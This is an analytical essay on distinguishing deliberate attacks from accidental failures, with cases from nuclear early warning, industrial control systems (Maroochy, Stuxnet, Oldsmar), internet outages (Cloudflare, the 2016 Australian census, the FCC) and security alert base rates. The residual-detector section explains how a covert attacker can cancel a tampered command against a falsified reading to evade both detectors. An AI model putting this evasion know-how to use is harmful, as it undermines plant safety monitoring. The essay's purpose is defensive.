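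SAC ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. The crew of a B-52 already flying near Thule then radioed the base and reported that nothing had happened to it. Alan Phillips's *20 Mishaps That Might Have Started Accidental Nuclear War* (1998) attributes the failure to an overheated motor at a relay station in Colorado, through which all the supposedly separate lines ran. The one-in-a-million figure had never applied, because a single motor could cut every line. The aircraft's radio was useful because it did not depend on that station.

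The case also shows that a sensor's silence is evidence of no attack only if someone knows the sensor is working. In 1980, NORAD continuously checked its lines so that no one would mistake a dead line for the absence of an attack, and those checks became the source of the false warnings.

During a large solar flare in May 1967, all three of the northern early-warning radars, in Alaska, Greenland and England, appeared to be jammed, which American commanders would have regarded as an act of war. *The May 1967 Great Storm and Radio Disruption Event* (Knipp et al., 2016) recounts the response. Commanders prepared additional aircraft for launch. But the Air Force had recently begun to employ solar forecasters, some of them at NORAD, and they reported that the Sun was emitting a huge burst of radio noise. The aircraft stayed on the ground. All three radars were in daylight, where the noise could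 reach them, and the interference faded as the burst did.

Ahmed and colleagues' rule of thumb, that several devices changing state together suggests an attack, would have wrongly indicated an attack in both 1961 and 1967. In 1967 the Sun disrupted three radars thousands of kilometres apart, and it took a specialist, whom NORAD would not have had a few years earlier, to think of that cause.

In January 1995, scientists launched a Black Brant XII research rocket from northern Norway towards the North Pole to study the upper atmosphere. It climbed to about 1,500 kilometres, in view of a Russian early-warning radar on the Kola peninsula, and by all indications the warning system raised an alarm. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but Podvig thinks the notice most likely never reached the radar's operators. The rocket was also much larger than any Norway had previously launched from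 the site.

The next day President Boris Yeltsin said that he had used his nuclear suitcase to confer with the military leadership during the incident, a claim that made the rocket famous. Podvig doubts it. No disinterested source with knowledge of the events has confirmed that anyone activated the terminals that day, and some evidence suggests that officials demonstrated one to Yeltsin the day after. Even if the conference took place, the standard procedure would have allowed the leaders to send only the preliminary command, and there is no report that they did. Waiting would have helped them judge correctly, since every further minute of tracking showed the rocket heading for the Pole. Norway has since changed how it gives notice of its launches.

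## Attack or breakdown in industrial plants

All known errors by missile-warning systems are false alarms, because nobody has yet launched the attack they exist to detect. Industrial plants have had both false alarms and missed attacks. A plant's sensors measure water levels, pressures and the like. Small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers use the readings to run pumps and valves, and operators supervise them from screens that may be many kilometres away. Pumps burn out and sensors drift all the time, but saboteurs have sometimes caused the same symptoms deliberately.

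### A burnt-out pump and a login from Russia

In November 2011 a pump failed at Curran-Gardner, a small water district near Springfield, Illinois. A technician found in the control system's logs that someone had logged in from a Russian internet address five months earlier. Analysts at the state's terrorism and intelligence centre heard about this and wrote in a report that hackers had stolen passwords from a software supplier, entered the system from Russia and switched equipment on and off until the pump burned out. When the report leaked, newspapers described what would have been the first foreign cyberattack known to have damaged an American utility.

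The login belonged to Jim Mimlitz, a contractor who had helped to set up the system. He was on a family holiday in Russia in June when the district called and asked him to look at some data, and he logged in from there. The analysts saw his user name beside the Russian address in the log and took it as a sign that someone had stolen his password, but nobody called him to check. Investigators from the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security did speak to him. The pump had broken down on its own, and less than two weeks after the report the investigators announced that they had found no evidence of an intrusion.

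An attack would explain both the login from Russia and the failed pump, but the analysts also needed to estimate how often a pump that fails on its own has an odd login somewhere in the previous five months of logs. Suppose this happens one time in 50, and that every attacker would leave such a login. The login then has a likelihood ratio of 50. If one pump failure in 100,000 is sabotage, the login raises the probability of sabotage to only about one in 2,000. The analysts had enough reason to telephone the man named in the log, but far too little evidence to report a foreign attack.

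### Sabotage that looked like teething trouble

Maroochy Shire, on the coast of Queensland, made the opposite mistake. Early in 2000 its newly installed sewage control system began to malfunction. Pumps did not run when they should have, alarms did not reach the central computer, and the computer lost contact with some of the 142 pumping stations. The council and its contractor, Hunter Watertech, at first suspected the usual problems of a new system. Engineers checked the equipment and reinstalled the software, but the faults kept coming back.

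One of the contractor's engineers then began recording the radio messages between the stations and the central computer. Some of the harmful messages carried the identity number of pumping station 14. The engineer inspected that station, found nothing wrong and gave it a new number. Any later message carrying the number 14 therefore had to come from somebody else. When the engineer blocked these messages, the sender switched to another number, which a broken radio would be unlikely to do.

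On 23 April police stopped a car driven by Vitek Boden, a former Hunter Watertech supervisor whom the council had turned down for a job. The car contained a laptop, a radio and a pumping-station controller that belonged to the company. A court later sent Boden to prison for two years for the sabotage, which had released about 800,000 litres of raw sewage into parks, waterways and the grounds of a hotel.

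It was sensible to suspect a fault first, since new control systems often misbehave and hardly anyone had attacked a sewage works before. But when a repair doesn't work, an attack becomes more likely. If reinstalling the software fixes nine in ten such faults and never stops an attacker, a reinstallation that doesn't help multiplies the odds of an attack by ten. The people at Maroochy had collected evidence of this kind for weeks before anyone looked at the radio traffic.

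### Damage designed to pass as wear

Boden's interference was crude enough for one engineer to catch. The designers of Stuxnet, which damaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran, worked much harder to make their attack look like a series of chance breakdowns. One version let the centrifuges spin normally for weeks, at 1,064 revolutions per second, then sped them up to 1,410 for 15 minutes. About four weeks later it slowed them almost to a standstill for 50 minutes. An earlier version closed valves to raise the pressure inside the centrifuges while showing operators a 21-second loop of normal sensor readings.

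Ralph Langner, a German specialist in industrial security who analysed the code, argues that the attackers could have wrecked many centrifuges at once but chose instead to shorten the machines' lives, so that Iranian engineers would look for defects in design or manufacture. These centrifuges broke often even without interference, so the engineers could easily attribute the extra breakages to ordinary faults.

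If ordinary wear destroys 900 machines a year and sabotage destroys another 900, each broken machine is equally likely to have failed from either cause, and examining it may not show which. The doubled total would be noticeable, but a bad batch of parts could also double it. A Belarusian antivirus company instead found the malware in June 2010 by investigating computers in Iran that kept restarting.

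### An incident that nobody has settled

On 5 February 2021 an operator at the water plant in Oldsmar, Florida, reported that the cursor had moved by itself. It had raised the setting for sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical that plants use to control acidity, from 100 parts per million to 11,100. The operator put the setting back at once. Three days later the county sheriff announced that an intruder had got in through remote-access software, and federal agencies warned other water plants.

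In 2023 Al Braithwaite, Oldsmar's city manager at the time of the incident, said that there had been no hacker and that an employee had probably made the change by mistake. The FBI said it had not been able to confirm that a targeted intrusion started the incident. That does not confirm a mistake, and the public evidence is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

Many lists of attacks on water supplies still include Oldsmar. Confirmed attacks are so rare that one doubtful entry like this can noticeably change an estimate of the base rate, or cause a classifier trained on the list to learn a false pattern. Such lists need a category for unresolved cases, just as a detector needs a way to abstain.

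### A probability network for a floodgate sensor

At Maroochy and Curran-Gardner, telling an attack from a breakdown depended on somebody thinking of the right check. Researchers at Delft University of Technology have tried to build the checks into a tool. They chose the case of a floodgate sensor that reports the wrong water level because operators usually assume such a problem is a fault and respond to it as one (Chockalingam, 2020, *Distinguishing Attacks and Failures in Industrial Control Systems*).

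The tool is a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain facts joined by arrows, with a table of probabilities for each fact. When an operator enters what is known, the network uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of the other facts. *Combining Bayesian Networks and Fishbone Diagrams* (Chockalingam, Pieters and colleagues, 2019) describes its three layers. The middle layer contains the question of why the sensor is wrong. Above it are contributory factors, which are conditions that existed before the problem, such as poor locks or neglected maintenance. Below it are observations made afterwards, such as whether cleaning the sensor corrects its readings.

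This early version allowed three answers: attack, technical failure, and "others", which covered causes such as an operator putting the sensor in the wrong place. It also allowed a single factor, such as outdated technology, to make both attacks and failures more likely. The later versions have only two answers, and each factor makes one of them more likely. They use a shortcut for filling in the probabilities that works only with yes-or-no variables.

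Some shortcut is necessary. With eight contributory factors, each present or absent, there are 256 combinations, and no expert can give a considered probability for every one. The shortcut, known as a DeMorgan model, needs only nine numbers:

P(attack) = [1 − (1 − L)(1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…] × (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)…

L is the probability of an attack when none of the listed factors is present. Each v is the strength of a factor that favours attack, and each d is the strength of a factor that favours failure. The formula includes only the factors that apply to the sensor being assessed.

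Chockalingam demonstrates an update with example values. L is 0.15, weak physical access control has a strength of 0.50, and a lack of checks on the sensor's data has a strength of 0.25. For a well-maintained sensor with both weaknesses, the formula gives a probability of attack of 1 − 0.85 × 0.50 × 0.75, or about 68%. The operator then enters that there are abnormalities at other locations and that recalibrating the sensor has not corrected it, and the probability rises to 97.3%.

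Together, the two observations raise the odds of an attack from about 2 to 1 to about 36 to 1, a likelihood ratio of roughly 17. That is useful evidence, but the result depends heavily on the starting odds. If only one wrong reading in 1,000 at such a sensor were due to an attack, the same observations would put the probability of an attack at only 1.7%.

### Where the floodgate probabilities come from

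Chockalingam (2021) had no records of attacks or failures for the full floodgate model, because the Dutch water sector considers them too sensitive to release. The model's probabilities came from ten people who work on the safety or security of the sector's control systems, five through a workshop and five through a questionnaire. They were told to assume a floodgate of very high criticality and a "substantial" threat level, and they chose probabilities from a scale labelled in both words and figures. The study averaged their answers with equal weight.

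Five of the eight factors in this model make attack more likely: easy physical access, easy network access, software in the sensor, missing firmware updates and no checks on the data. The other three make failure more likely: poor maintenance, no shielding against electromagnetic interference, and a site exposed to weather, fouling or passing ships. With only the first five present, the model puts the probability of attack at 97%. Adding poor maintenance lowers it to 24%, and adding all three failure factors lowers it to 2%.

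The 97% applies before any tests are run. It implies that when an insecure but well-maintained sensor gives a wrong reading, an attacker is nearly always to blame. Yet specialists in the sector had told the researchers that they knew of few or no cyberattacks on their infrastructure. Attacks on insecure sensors are possible but not necessarily common, and these sensors can also break without being attacked.

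The formula partly explains why the figure is so high. It treats every weakness as a separate source of attacks, so five weaknesses that each gave a 50% chance of attack would together give 97%. But several weaknesses may be part of the same route of attack. An intruder who exploits old firmware over an open network needs both, so counting them separately exaggerates the danger.

The questions put to experts also do not match the formula. To find the strength of poor maintenance, Chockalingam asks how probable a failure is when maintenance is the only thing wrong, and uses the answer as d, which is 0.85 in the worked example. But L already makes a failure 85% probable when nothing is wrong, so an expert who gave both answers would be saying that poor maintenance makes no difference. The formula instead cuts the probability of attack from 15% to about 2%. The question also tells experts to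 rule out causes that the model does not list, but this does not resolve the mismatch, because the formula would then make a failure certain.

The bottom layer can also give wrong results when observations share a cause, because the network treats them as independent given whether there was an attack. If one failed power supply disrupted both a second sensor and other components, the network would count this as two separate signs of attack.

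The researchers showed the model's diagram to five experts, who found nothing missing or out of place, and ran the model on two invented scenarios. In the first, the sensor was hard to reach and badly maintained, its cable had deteriorated, and cleaning it restored correct readings. The model gave the highest probability to a technical failure. In the second, the sensor was well maintained but easy to reach, and another sensor was also wrong, so the model gave the highest probability to an attack.

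These checks show that experts find the list of factors reasonable and that the network's probabilities move in the intended direction when those factors change. Nobody has compared the probabilities with real outcomes, so the network's error rate and calibration are unknown. Chockalingam acknowledges that it is still unclear how far an operator should trust the result, and proposes trials on a replica of the floodgate, but no such replica exists in the Netherlands. Until such trials are done, the network is more useful as a checklist than as a source of probabilities. It would at least prompt an operator to clean the sensor, compare it with a second one and look for suspicious network traffic before deciding.

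### Following a reading through the software

Ahsan and colleagues' method for solar panels, batteries and vehicle chargers looks for where a number went wrong, and it doesn't need an expert's estimate of how common attacks are. In these systems, a device measures its power output, a network carries the measurement to a control program, and the program calculates a command and sends it back.

The analysis starts from the program variables that hold the suspect measurements. It traces their data in both directions to build a dependency graph, a map of every step that could have affected the result. An algorithm then removes steps of little importance. In the case studies, this reduced the graph from 57 steps to 41.

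The next stage compares three records of the same value: the measurement in the field, the network packet that carried it and the program's own log. One set of patterns checks whether the three agree and whether the value is unusual compared with past normal operation. Another follows the value through the program and checks whether each step changes it as the calculation should. The results for the five cases were as follows.

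| What had happened | What the records showed | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment fault | The same abnormal value in all three records | Fault |
| False data injected on the network | Packet and log agree, but differ from the field measurement | False data |
| Attack on the program's memory | Normal measurements, then an unexpected change inside the program | Memory attack |
| Attack on the program's memory | Slightly unusual measurements, then an unexpected change inside the program | Memory attack |
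| Equipment fault, plus a packet altered by an attacker | Packet and log agree, but differ from the field measurement | False data |

In the last case, the misclassified one, a real fault had pushed a reading far outside its normal range, and an attacker had lowered the figure in the packet by about 4%. The pattern for a fault requires all three records to agree, so this small change hid the fault. The analyst would correctly conclude that someone had tampered with the data, but would not learn that the equipment was broken. Judging the field measurement separately would have revealed both problems, because it was abnormal whatever the packet contained.

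The patterns can also fail if an attacker falsifies a value inside the sensor, because all three records will then contain the same false number, as they would in a fault. A fault in the communications equipment can also look like an attack. A system that treated every mismatch as injected data would have attributed NORAD's false warnings of June 1980 to an intruder.

Ahsan and colleagues constructed the events in all five cases themselves and give no accuracy figures, though they plan to build a larger benchmark with an industrial partner. A human analyst still selects the relevant paths and draws the final conclusion. The method's main advantage over the floodgate network is that an engineer can check its reasoning, because a conclusion of "false data" comes with two numbers that should have matched and did not.

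### Watching both ends of the control loop

Control engineers can locate interference by prediction as well as by comparing logs. A detector with a good model of the plant calculates the readings a command should produce and subtracts them from the actual sensor readings. The difference, called the residual, depends on whether the detector is beside the controller or beside the machinery, because an attacker on the network between them can change both the outgoing commands and the returning readings.

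Let G be the effect that a command should have on the reading. Suppose an attacker adds a to the command and b to the returning reading, while a fault changes the plant's output by f. Ignoring noise and errors in the model, the residuals are

at the controller: G·a + b + f

at the plant: f

The detector at the controller reacts both to faults and to data altered on the network, but cannot distinguish between them. The detector at the plant uses the command the plant received and the sensor reading before it crosses the network, so its residual reflects only faults. If both residuals are large and equal, a fault is the likely cause. If only the controller's residual is large, someone or something has changed the data in transit.

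A well-informed attacker can defeat both detectors by choosing b to cancel G·a. For example, if a controller orders a pump to raise the water in a tank by 10 centimetres, the attacker can change the order to 30 and subtract 20 from the reading sent back to the controller. The controller then receives a reading of 10, which matches its order. The detector beside the tank receives an order for 30 and a reading of 30, which also match. Neither detector raises an alarm, and the tank may overflow.

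This is a covert attack. Better analysis of the data at either end will not reveal it, because each end's data is exactly what a healthy plant would produce. Comparing the order sent with the order received would expose it at once. The same comparison would also expose another stealthy attack, in which a false command causes internal motion in the plant that its sensors do not register. But the data for the comparison has to travel over a channel the attacker does not control, or the attacker will falsify it too.

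A detector at each end still cannot identify an attack inside the equipment. A sensor with tampered software produces the same f as a sensor that has drifted. Stuxnet ran on the industrial controllers, so it could have tampered with any detector running on them. Telling a fault from an attack there requires other evidence, such as a check of the controller's software against a trusted copy, or an independent speed gauge on the machine.

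### Few attacks to learn from, and some that are also faults

Researchers lack real attacks to test any of these methods on. Even if the method of Ahsan and colleagues had been right about five out of five incidents drawn at random from real plants, its true accuracy could still have been as low as 55%, at the 95% confidence level. Staged attacks can supply more cases. Chockalingam points to exercises at a water-treatment testbed in Singapore, where one team attacks and another defends. Researchers could ask the attackers which weaknesses helped them and the defenders which tests revealed the attack.

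Such exercises can improve estimates of what attacks look like, but not of how often they happen, because the organisers decide how many to stage. The exercises also reflect the habits of the people who take part. Boden knew the Maroochy system because he had worked on it, and a visiting team might never have thought to impersonate a pumping station by radio.

A model that must choose between fault and attack cannot report both when both are present, and more data would not fix this. Separate answers to whether something has broken and whether someone has interfered allow for all four combinations. In the fifth case above, both answers would be yes, and the operator would know to repair the equipment and shut out the intruder.

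## Internet outages first blamed on attackers

Engineers at water plants can go a whole career without seeing an attack, but companies that run internet services deal with attacks constantly, and their engineers may suspect an attacker first when something breaks. In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, a common kind, someone floods a website with requests from many hijacked devices until real users cannot get through. A software bug or a sudden crowd of real visitors can make a site just as unreachable.

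### A file with too many rows

Cloudflare carries traffic for many other companies' websites and filters out attacks and unwanted bots. On 18 November 2025, visitors to those sites began to see error pages, and most traffic took about three hours to recover. In *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, the company's chief executive, Prince (2025), rules out malicious activity of any kind as the cause.

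The failure began in one of Cloudflare's own defences, a bot filter that scores every request on whether a person or a program sent it. The scoring model reads a file of "features", the traits of a request that it should consider. Because bots change their tactics quickly, Cloudflare rebuilds this file every five minutes and sends it to its whole network.

1. At 11:05 UTC engineers changed the permissions on the database that supplies the file. Accounts that had been able to list only the main tables could now list the underlying tables too.
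2. The query that builds the file asked for the columns of a table by the table's name, without specifying a database. It now returned duplicates from the underlying tables.
3. The file normally held about 60 features. The new version held more than 200.
4. The traffic software reserves memory for the features in advance, up to a limit of 200. The longer file broke the limit, the code did not handle the resulting error, and the software crashed.
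5. Requests that depended on the bot filter received an error page.

Prince also writes that the file doubled in size. Doubling 60 features gives only 120, so the number of rows must have more than doubled.

Some customers were still on an older version of the traffic software, which kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. Those who had told Cloudflare to block bots therefore turned away many real people.

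### Why it looked like an attack

The failures came and went, which Prince calls very unusual for an internal error. Engineers were updating the database in stages, and every five minutes the query ran on either an updated part or an old one. The network failed when an updated part produced a bad file and recovered when an old part produced a good one. Once the update had reached every part, the failures became continuous.

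Then Cloudflare's status page went down. The company hosts it entirely outside its own network so that customers can still read it during an outage. Some engineers concluded that an attacker might be targeting both the network and the status page.

A series of record attacks had also preceded the outage. Ted Miracco, the head of a security company, recalls in SC Media's *Lesson from the Cloudflare outage* (2025) that Cloudflare had stopped an attack of 22.2 terabits per second that September. Aisuru, the botnet family behind it, had just hit Microsoft's cloud service with 15.7 terabits per second. Prince wrote in Cloudflare's chat room, "I worry this is the big botnet flexing," according to Brodkin's *Massive Cloudflare outage was triggered by file that suddenly doubled in size* (2025).

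Miracco thinks the theory of an attack was logical because Cloudflare's success against the botnet gave the botnet's operators a motive for revenge. But that success is also evidence that Cloudflare could withstand their attacks. The relevant base rate is the share of Cloudflare's large outages that attackers cause, which can be small even if attackers try every day.

### What the status page was worth

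Some invented numbers illustrate how much the loss of the status page should have changed a careful engineer's estimate of the odds of an attack. Suppose attackers cause one in ten outages of this size, so the odds of an attack start at 1 to 9. Suppose also that an attacker able to bring down Cloudflare would have a one in ten chance of taking down the status page too.

If the page is normally unavailable for one hour in 1,000, the chance of losing it during an unrelated fault is 0.1%. The likelihood ratio is then 10% divided by 0.1%, or 100. The odds of an attack rise to 100 to 9, and its probability rises from 10% to about 92%.

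But the rate of one hour in 1,000 applies to ordinary hours. When Cloudflare fails, its customers open the status page to find out why, and the crowd may overload it. If that happens in 5% of large outages, the likelihood ratio is only 2, and the probability of an attack rises to about 18%. Prince calls the page's failure a coincidence and does not mention a crowd. The engineers needed only to recognize that a crowd could be the cause. Officers at Strategic Air Command made a similar mistake in 1961, when they assumed that telephone lines on separate routes could not fail together by accident.

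### Three hours to a fix

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the database permissions |
| 11:28 | First errors on customers' traffic (Prince's opening paragraph gives 11:20) |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem, and engineers start work a minute later |
| 11:32–13:05 | The team tries to restore Workers KV, a storage service |
| 13:05 | Workers KV and the login service bypass the failing software, which reduces the damage |
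| 13:37 | The team is confident that the feature file is the trigger |
| 14:24 | Engineers stop new files from going out and test an old one successfully |
| 14:30 | A correct file reaches the whole network and most services recover |
| 17:06 | All services are back to normal |

The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cloudflare takes down half the internet* says that finding the cause took two and a half hours and that the botnet theory wasted time. Prince's account confirms only that the team first suspected an attack. It doesn't say for how long, and its timeline has no entry for the theory. For most of the first two hours, the engineers worked on Workers KV, which was failing because it relied on the crashed traffic software. They had mistaken a symptom for the cause, and they could have made that mistake without suspecting a botnet.

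The two mistakes may have overlapped. To relieve Workers KV, the team redirected traffic and put limits on accounts, which are also reasonable responses to an attack. Cloudflare's debugging tools added to the confusion by using so much computing power on the errors that the whole network slowed down, much as it might under a flood of requests. Still, the wrong theory can account for at most part of the 129 minutes between the first errors and 13:37. The team spent the remaining 53 minutes on the repair.

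Comparing the times of the failures with a list of recent changes would probably have been the fastest way to tell the two explanations apart. On its own, a change 23 minutes before the first errors is weak evidence, because a company of Cloudflare's size changes something almost all the time. The five-minute rhythm is much better evidence, because an attacker has no reason to start and stop on the schedule of an internal job, and few jobs both run every five minutes and send their output to every machine. As a test, the engineers could then have put an older file on a single machine, which would have kept failing if a flood of hostile requests was the cause.

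Matching an outage to a recent change does not prove it was an accident, since an intruder or a disloyal employee could have made the change. Somebody still has to ask the person named on the change about it, as the analysts in Illinois failed to do with the contractor who had logged in from Russia.

One of the repairs Cloudflare promised is for its software to check files that Cloudflare generates as strictly as it checks data from outsiders. An oversized file should then do no harm, whether it was made by mistake or as an attack.

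### A real attack and an imaginary theft

Cloudflare's engineers suspected an attack when there was none. On the night of Australia's census, 9 August 2016, a real attack led people to believe wrongly that there was a second, more serious one.

IBM ran the online form for the Australian Bureau of Statistics' 2016 census. After three smaller attempts during the day, a DDoS attack began at 7:28 p.m., and the site went down five minutes later. The Parliament of Australia's *The conduct of the 2016 census* puts the attack at about 1.5 gigabits per second, roughly a 15,000th the size of one Cloudflare stopped in 2025. Alastair MacGibbon, the prime minister's adviser on cyber security, told the inquiry that such a small attack should not have done so much damage. The damage was partly due to one of IBM's two routers losing its settings when staff restarted it.

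Meanwhile a monitoring screen showed a spike in data leaving the site, and some IBM employees feared that someone was stealing census answers. The screen's software treated every traffic report as covering 60 seconds, but during the attack the reports covered varying periods. The software plotted several minutes of traffic as if it were one minute's, so five minutes of steady traffic would have looked like a fivefold surge.

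The attack had disturbed the instrument, so the spike was weaker evidence of data theft than it would have been on an evening without an attack, even though the attack naturally made theft seem more likely. The site's two internet providers might have settled the matter with their own counts of outgoing traffic.

The Australian Bureau of Statistics closed the form because it could not tell whether the outgoing traffic was malicious or benign, according to its *2016 Census Overview*. This was sensible because more than two million households had already sent in personal details, and the bureau could reopen the form later. The minister responsible said the next day that the form would have stayed open if the attack, the router failure and the false alarm had not happened together (Australian Treasury transcript, 2016).

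According to a teaching case from the public-service school ANZSOG (2022), staff confirmed at around 2:30 a.m. that nobody had taken any data. The form stayed closed for another 36 hours while IBM strengthened its defences, so the false alarm accounts for only part of the shutdown's length.

IBM had earlier turned down a DDoS filter from one of those internet providers, Nextgen. The filter needed four weeks to learn the site's normal traffic, and no earlier week would resemble census night. IBM also worried that the filter would mistake millions of households filling in their forms for an attack. The worry was reasonable, although the site did handle the households' traffic.

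### An audience reported as an attack

On 7 May 2017 the comedian John Oliver urged television viewers to write to the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in support of net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. The FCC's comment system slowed badly. The agency's chief information officer, David Bray, announced that it had suffered multiple DDoS attacks, and its chairman, Ajit Pai, repeated the claim to Congress.

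The FCC's inspector general investigated and could not substantiate the reported attack. PC Gamer's *The DDoS attacks reported by the FCC last year didn't actually happen* quotes the report, which blamed a "flash crowd" of viewers who followed the programme's links, combined with flaws in the system's design that generated extra traffic. The investigators could not entirely rule out individual attempted attacks, but found that the suspicious traffic was tiny compared with the rest.

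Some FCC managers had heard that the programme might cover net neutrality, but none of them told the technical staff, so the people best placed to recognise the surge of visitors did not know it was coming. An unexplained flood of requests is fairly good evidence of an attack. After a television host has asked millions of people to visit the site, a flood is almost no evidence of one, because it would be expected anyway.

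The agency also did not act as if it believed its own announcement. According to passages of the report in Gizmodo's *Here's the Internal Report Proving the FCC Made Up a Cyberattack*, it had prepared none of the documents its procedures require after a cyber incident and had not referred the matter to the Department of Homeland Security. The report concludes that "at best" the FCC rushed to judgment, and that some managers presented shortcomings in their system as a crime. Gizmodo's headline makes the stronger claim that the FCC invented the attack. The inspector general referred the false statements made to Congress to the Justice Department, which declined to prosecute. Bray's account is missing because, according to a friend who spoke for him, investigators never contacted him.

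### The American outages of November 2026

In mid-November 2026 a run of failures made many Americans wonder whether their country was under attack. Microsoft's email stopped working for users around the world. On 13 November the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures nationwide for four hours. On 16 November a failure at JPMorgan Chase delayed online transactions at several large banks, and the next day Apple services and a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) had trouble. Matishak (2026) reports in *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech* that members of Congress from both parties feared foreign adversaries were secretly responsible.

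Senior officials denied this at a House hearing on 18 November. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that maintenance and technical changes had caused separate outages, and that there had been no coordinated or state-sponsored attack. Christopher Raia of the FBI said that agents had found no sign of malicious activity in any of the outages. Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, was "98 percent confident" that adversaries were not involved. He had earlier said on television that AI might have been responsible.

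Mullin's statement was the most useful of these because it quantified the doubt. A 2% chance that someone had attacked air traffic control is ample reason to keep investigating, as the FBI did, but far too little to accuse anyone. Clayton's statement was narrower than it may have sounded, since a criminal can still have caused one of several uncoordinated outages.

Officials and security specialists attributed the outages to organisations rushing to fix security flaws, which AI tools now find much faster than before. Microsoft dealt with more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Yuval Itzchakov, who runs the technical side of a security company, told the paper that emergency fixes reach core systems within hours, often without full testing.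 Banks and the NSA reportedly blamed rushed fixes as well (Stanciuc, *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, 2026).

If that is right, the outages could have clustered without coordination, because many organisations were changing their systems under the same pressure. Public attention probably made the cluster look bigger. Only a few thousand of Apple's hundreds of millions of users reported problems, according to ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026), and in another week few people would have noticed.

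Two of the analysts in ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) found the officials' explanation plausible, but Vasant Dhar, who teaches data science at New York University, said that "no one has fully explained anything". Senator Mark Warner thought the evidence so far pointed to legitimate security work and said investigators still had to determine what caused the incidents, according to Kitson (2026), in *Old infrastructure, AI-driven fixes behind wave of US outages*.

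The fullest explanation since then is for the flight disruption, and it does not involve a security fix. The FAA was replacing old copper lines with optical fibre. Its head, Bryan Bedford, told Congress on 1 December that technicians had failed to install a new router in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October. On 13 November a technician forced the installation through, although a flaw in the fibre line made the router hard to configure. This set off a flood of messages on a backup copper line, which spread through the network and disrupted radar and radio at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic (Newsday, *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router*, 2026). Airlines cancelled more than 16,000 flights, according to Gulf News' *How a router installation in rural Arkansas*.

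L3Harris, the contractor that maintains the network, instead blames an incompatibility between two types of router, which the change from copper to fibre made worse. L3Harris has an obvious interest in blaming the equipment rather than the installation, but both accounts describe an accident.

The accident behind the FAA systems failure that grounded U.S. flights nationwide affected older equipment on the network much like a denial-of-service attack. CP24's *Cause of U.S. FAA systems failure that grounded flights nationwide identified* (2026) reports 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. The strongest sign of a fault was that the attempts came from a router a technician had switched on that same day.

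The other organisations' public explanations were much less detailed. Chase blamed a "software bug", Apple blamed an internal update and the NSA blamed routine maintenance. All three fit the idea that changes to old and complicated systems cause outages, but none is detailed enough to show that a hurried security fix was the cause.

Mullin proposed asking companies to warn their customers before large upgrades. Outsiders could then compare an outage with a list of recent changes, as Cloudflare's engineers could have done from the inside. But attackers would read the same notices and could time an attack to look like a botched upgrade.

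## Security alerts and automatic responses

In a security operations centre, people and software judge thousands of times a day whether small events are accidents, faults or deliberate attacks. The centre's sensors compare network traffic, logins and running programs with fixed rules or with past behaviour, and raise an alert when something matches a rule or looks unusual. Junior analysts, or software doing their job, then close each alert or pass it on for a fuller investigation. Some alerts also trigger an automatic response, such as blocking an internet address or disabling an account.

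### Two intrusions in 100,000 events

This field popularized the argument that most alarms about rare attacks will be false. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small installation whose computers write a million log records and face two attempted intrusions a day. An intrusion leaves traces in about ten records, so Axelsson counted every ten records as one event, which gives 100,000 events a day, including two intrusions.

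Suppose there are two intrusions and 100,000 harmless events a day. A detector that catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on only one harmless event in 100,000 will produce two real alarms and one false alarm a day, so about two-thirds of its alarms will be real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, 58% of its alarms will still be real. But if the false-alarm rate rises to one in 1,000, there will be 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of alarms will be real even if the detector catches every intrusion.

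The false-alarm rate therefore matters far more than the detection rate. In the test results Axelsson reviewed, several detectors had false-alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high. More than 20 years later, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) found that people still did not understand how low the rate has to be.

Because intrusions are rare, a detector will also be right almost every time it doesn't raise an alert, even if it can't detect intrusions at all. With two intrusions in 100,000 events, a detector that never fired would be right about 99.998% of events.

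Axelsson's requirement also depends on how many false alarms people will tolerate. No experiments had measured this for intrusion detection, so Axelsson used studies of plant operators, which suggested that most would lose faith in an alarm that was wrong half the time. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) argues for tolerating false alarms. Its detector, which flags misuse of ordinary system commands, raised many more of them than its designers expected. They traced the excess to the base rate but advised against suppressing it, because they would rather have analysts sift through false alarms than miss an attack. That advice is reasonable if analysts receive a hundred alarms a day, but not if they receive ten thousand.

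### When two detectors agree

Requiring two alerts before acting can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose two detectors each catch 70% of Axelsson's intrusions and raise a false alarm on one harmless event in 1,000. Each detector's alarms are right about 1.4% of the time. If their errors are independent, both will fire on 49% of intrusions and on one harmless event in a million, so a double alarm will be right about 91% of the time. But the centre will miss 51% of intrusions instead of 30%.

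Now suppose that one in ten of the first detector's false alarms has a cause that also sets off the second, such as a backup job that reads thousands of files and then sends them across the network. False double alarms rise from one every ten days to ten a day, and the chance that a double alarm signals a real attack falls to about 9%. Almost all of these false double alarms come from the shared cause, so removing it would help much more than improving either detector.

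### Unusual behaviour is not always hostile

At 2 a.m., an administrator's account logs in to 40 file servers, reads most of their files, and sends them to an address the company has never used. The administrator may have written a script to move old files to new storage. Someone may have entered the wrong destination in the backup settings. Or an attacker may have the administrator's password.

An anomaly detector may give all three events the same score, even though the script is harmless, the backup is a fault, and the theft is an attack. The backup still needs stopping, because it is sending company files to the wrong place, but nobody should accuse the administrator of anything.

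Other records can show whether the cause was a script, a misconfigured backup program or a thief. An approved change request would support the first explanation, and a wrong address in the backup program's settings would support the second. The centre could also telephone the administrator, which is safer than sending an email that a thief might read and answer.

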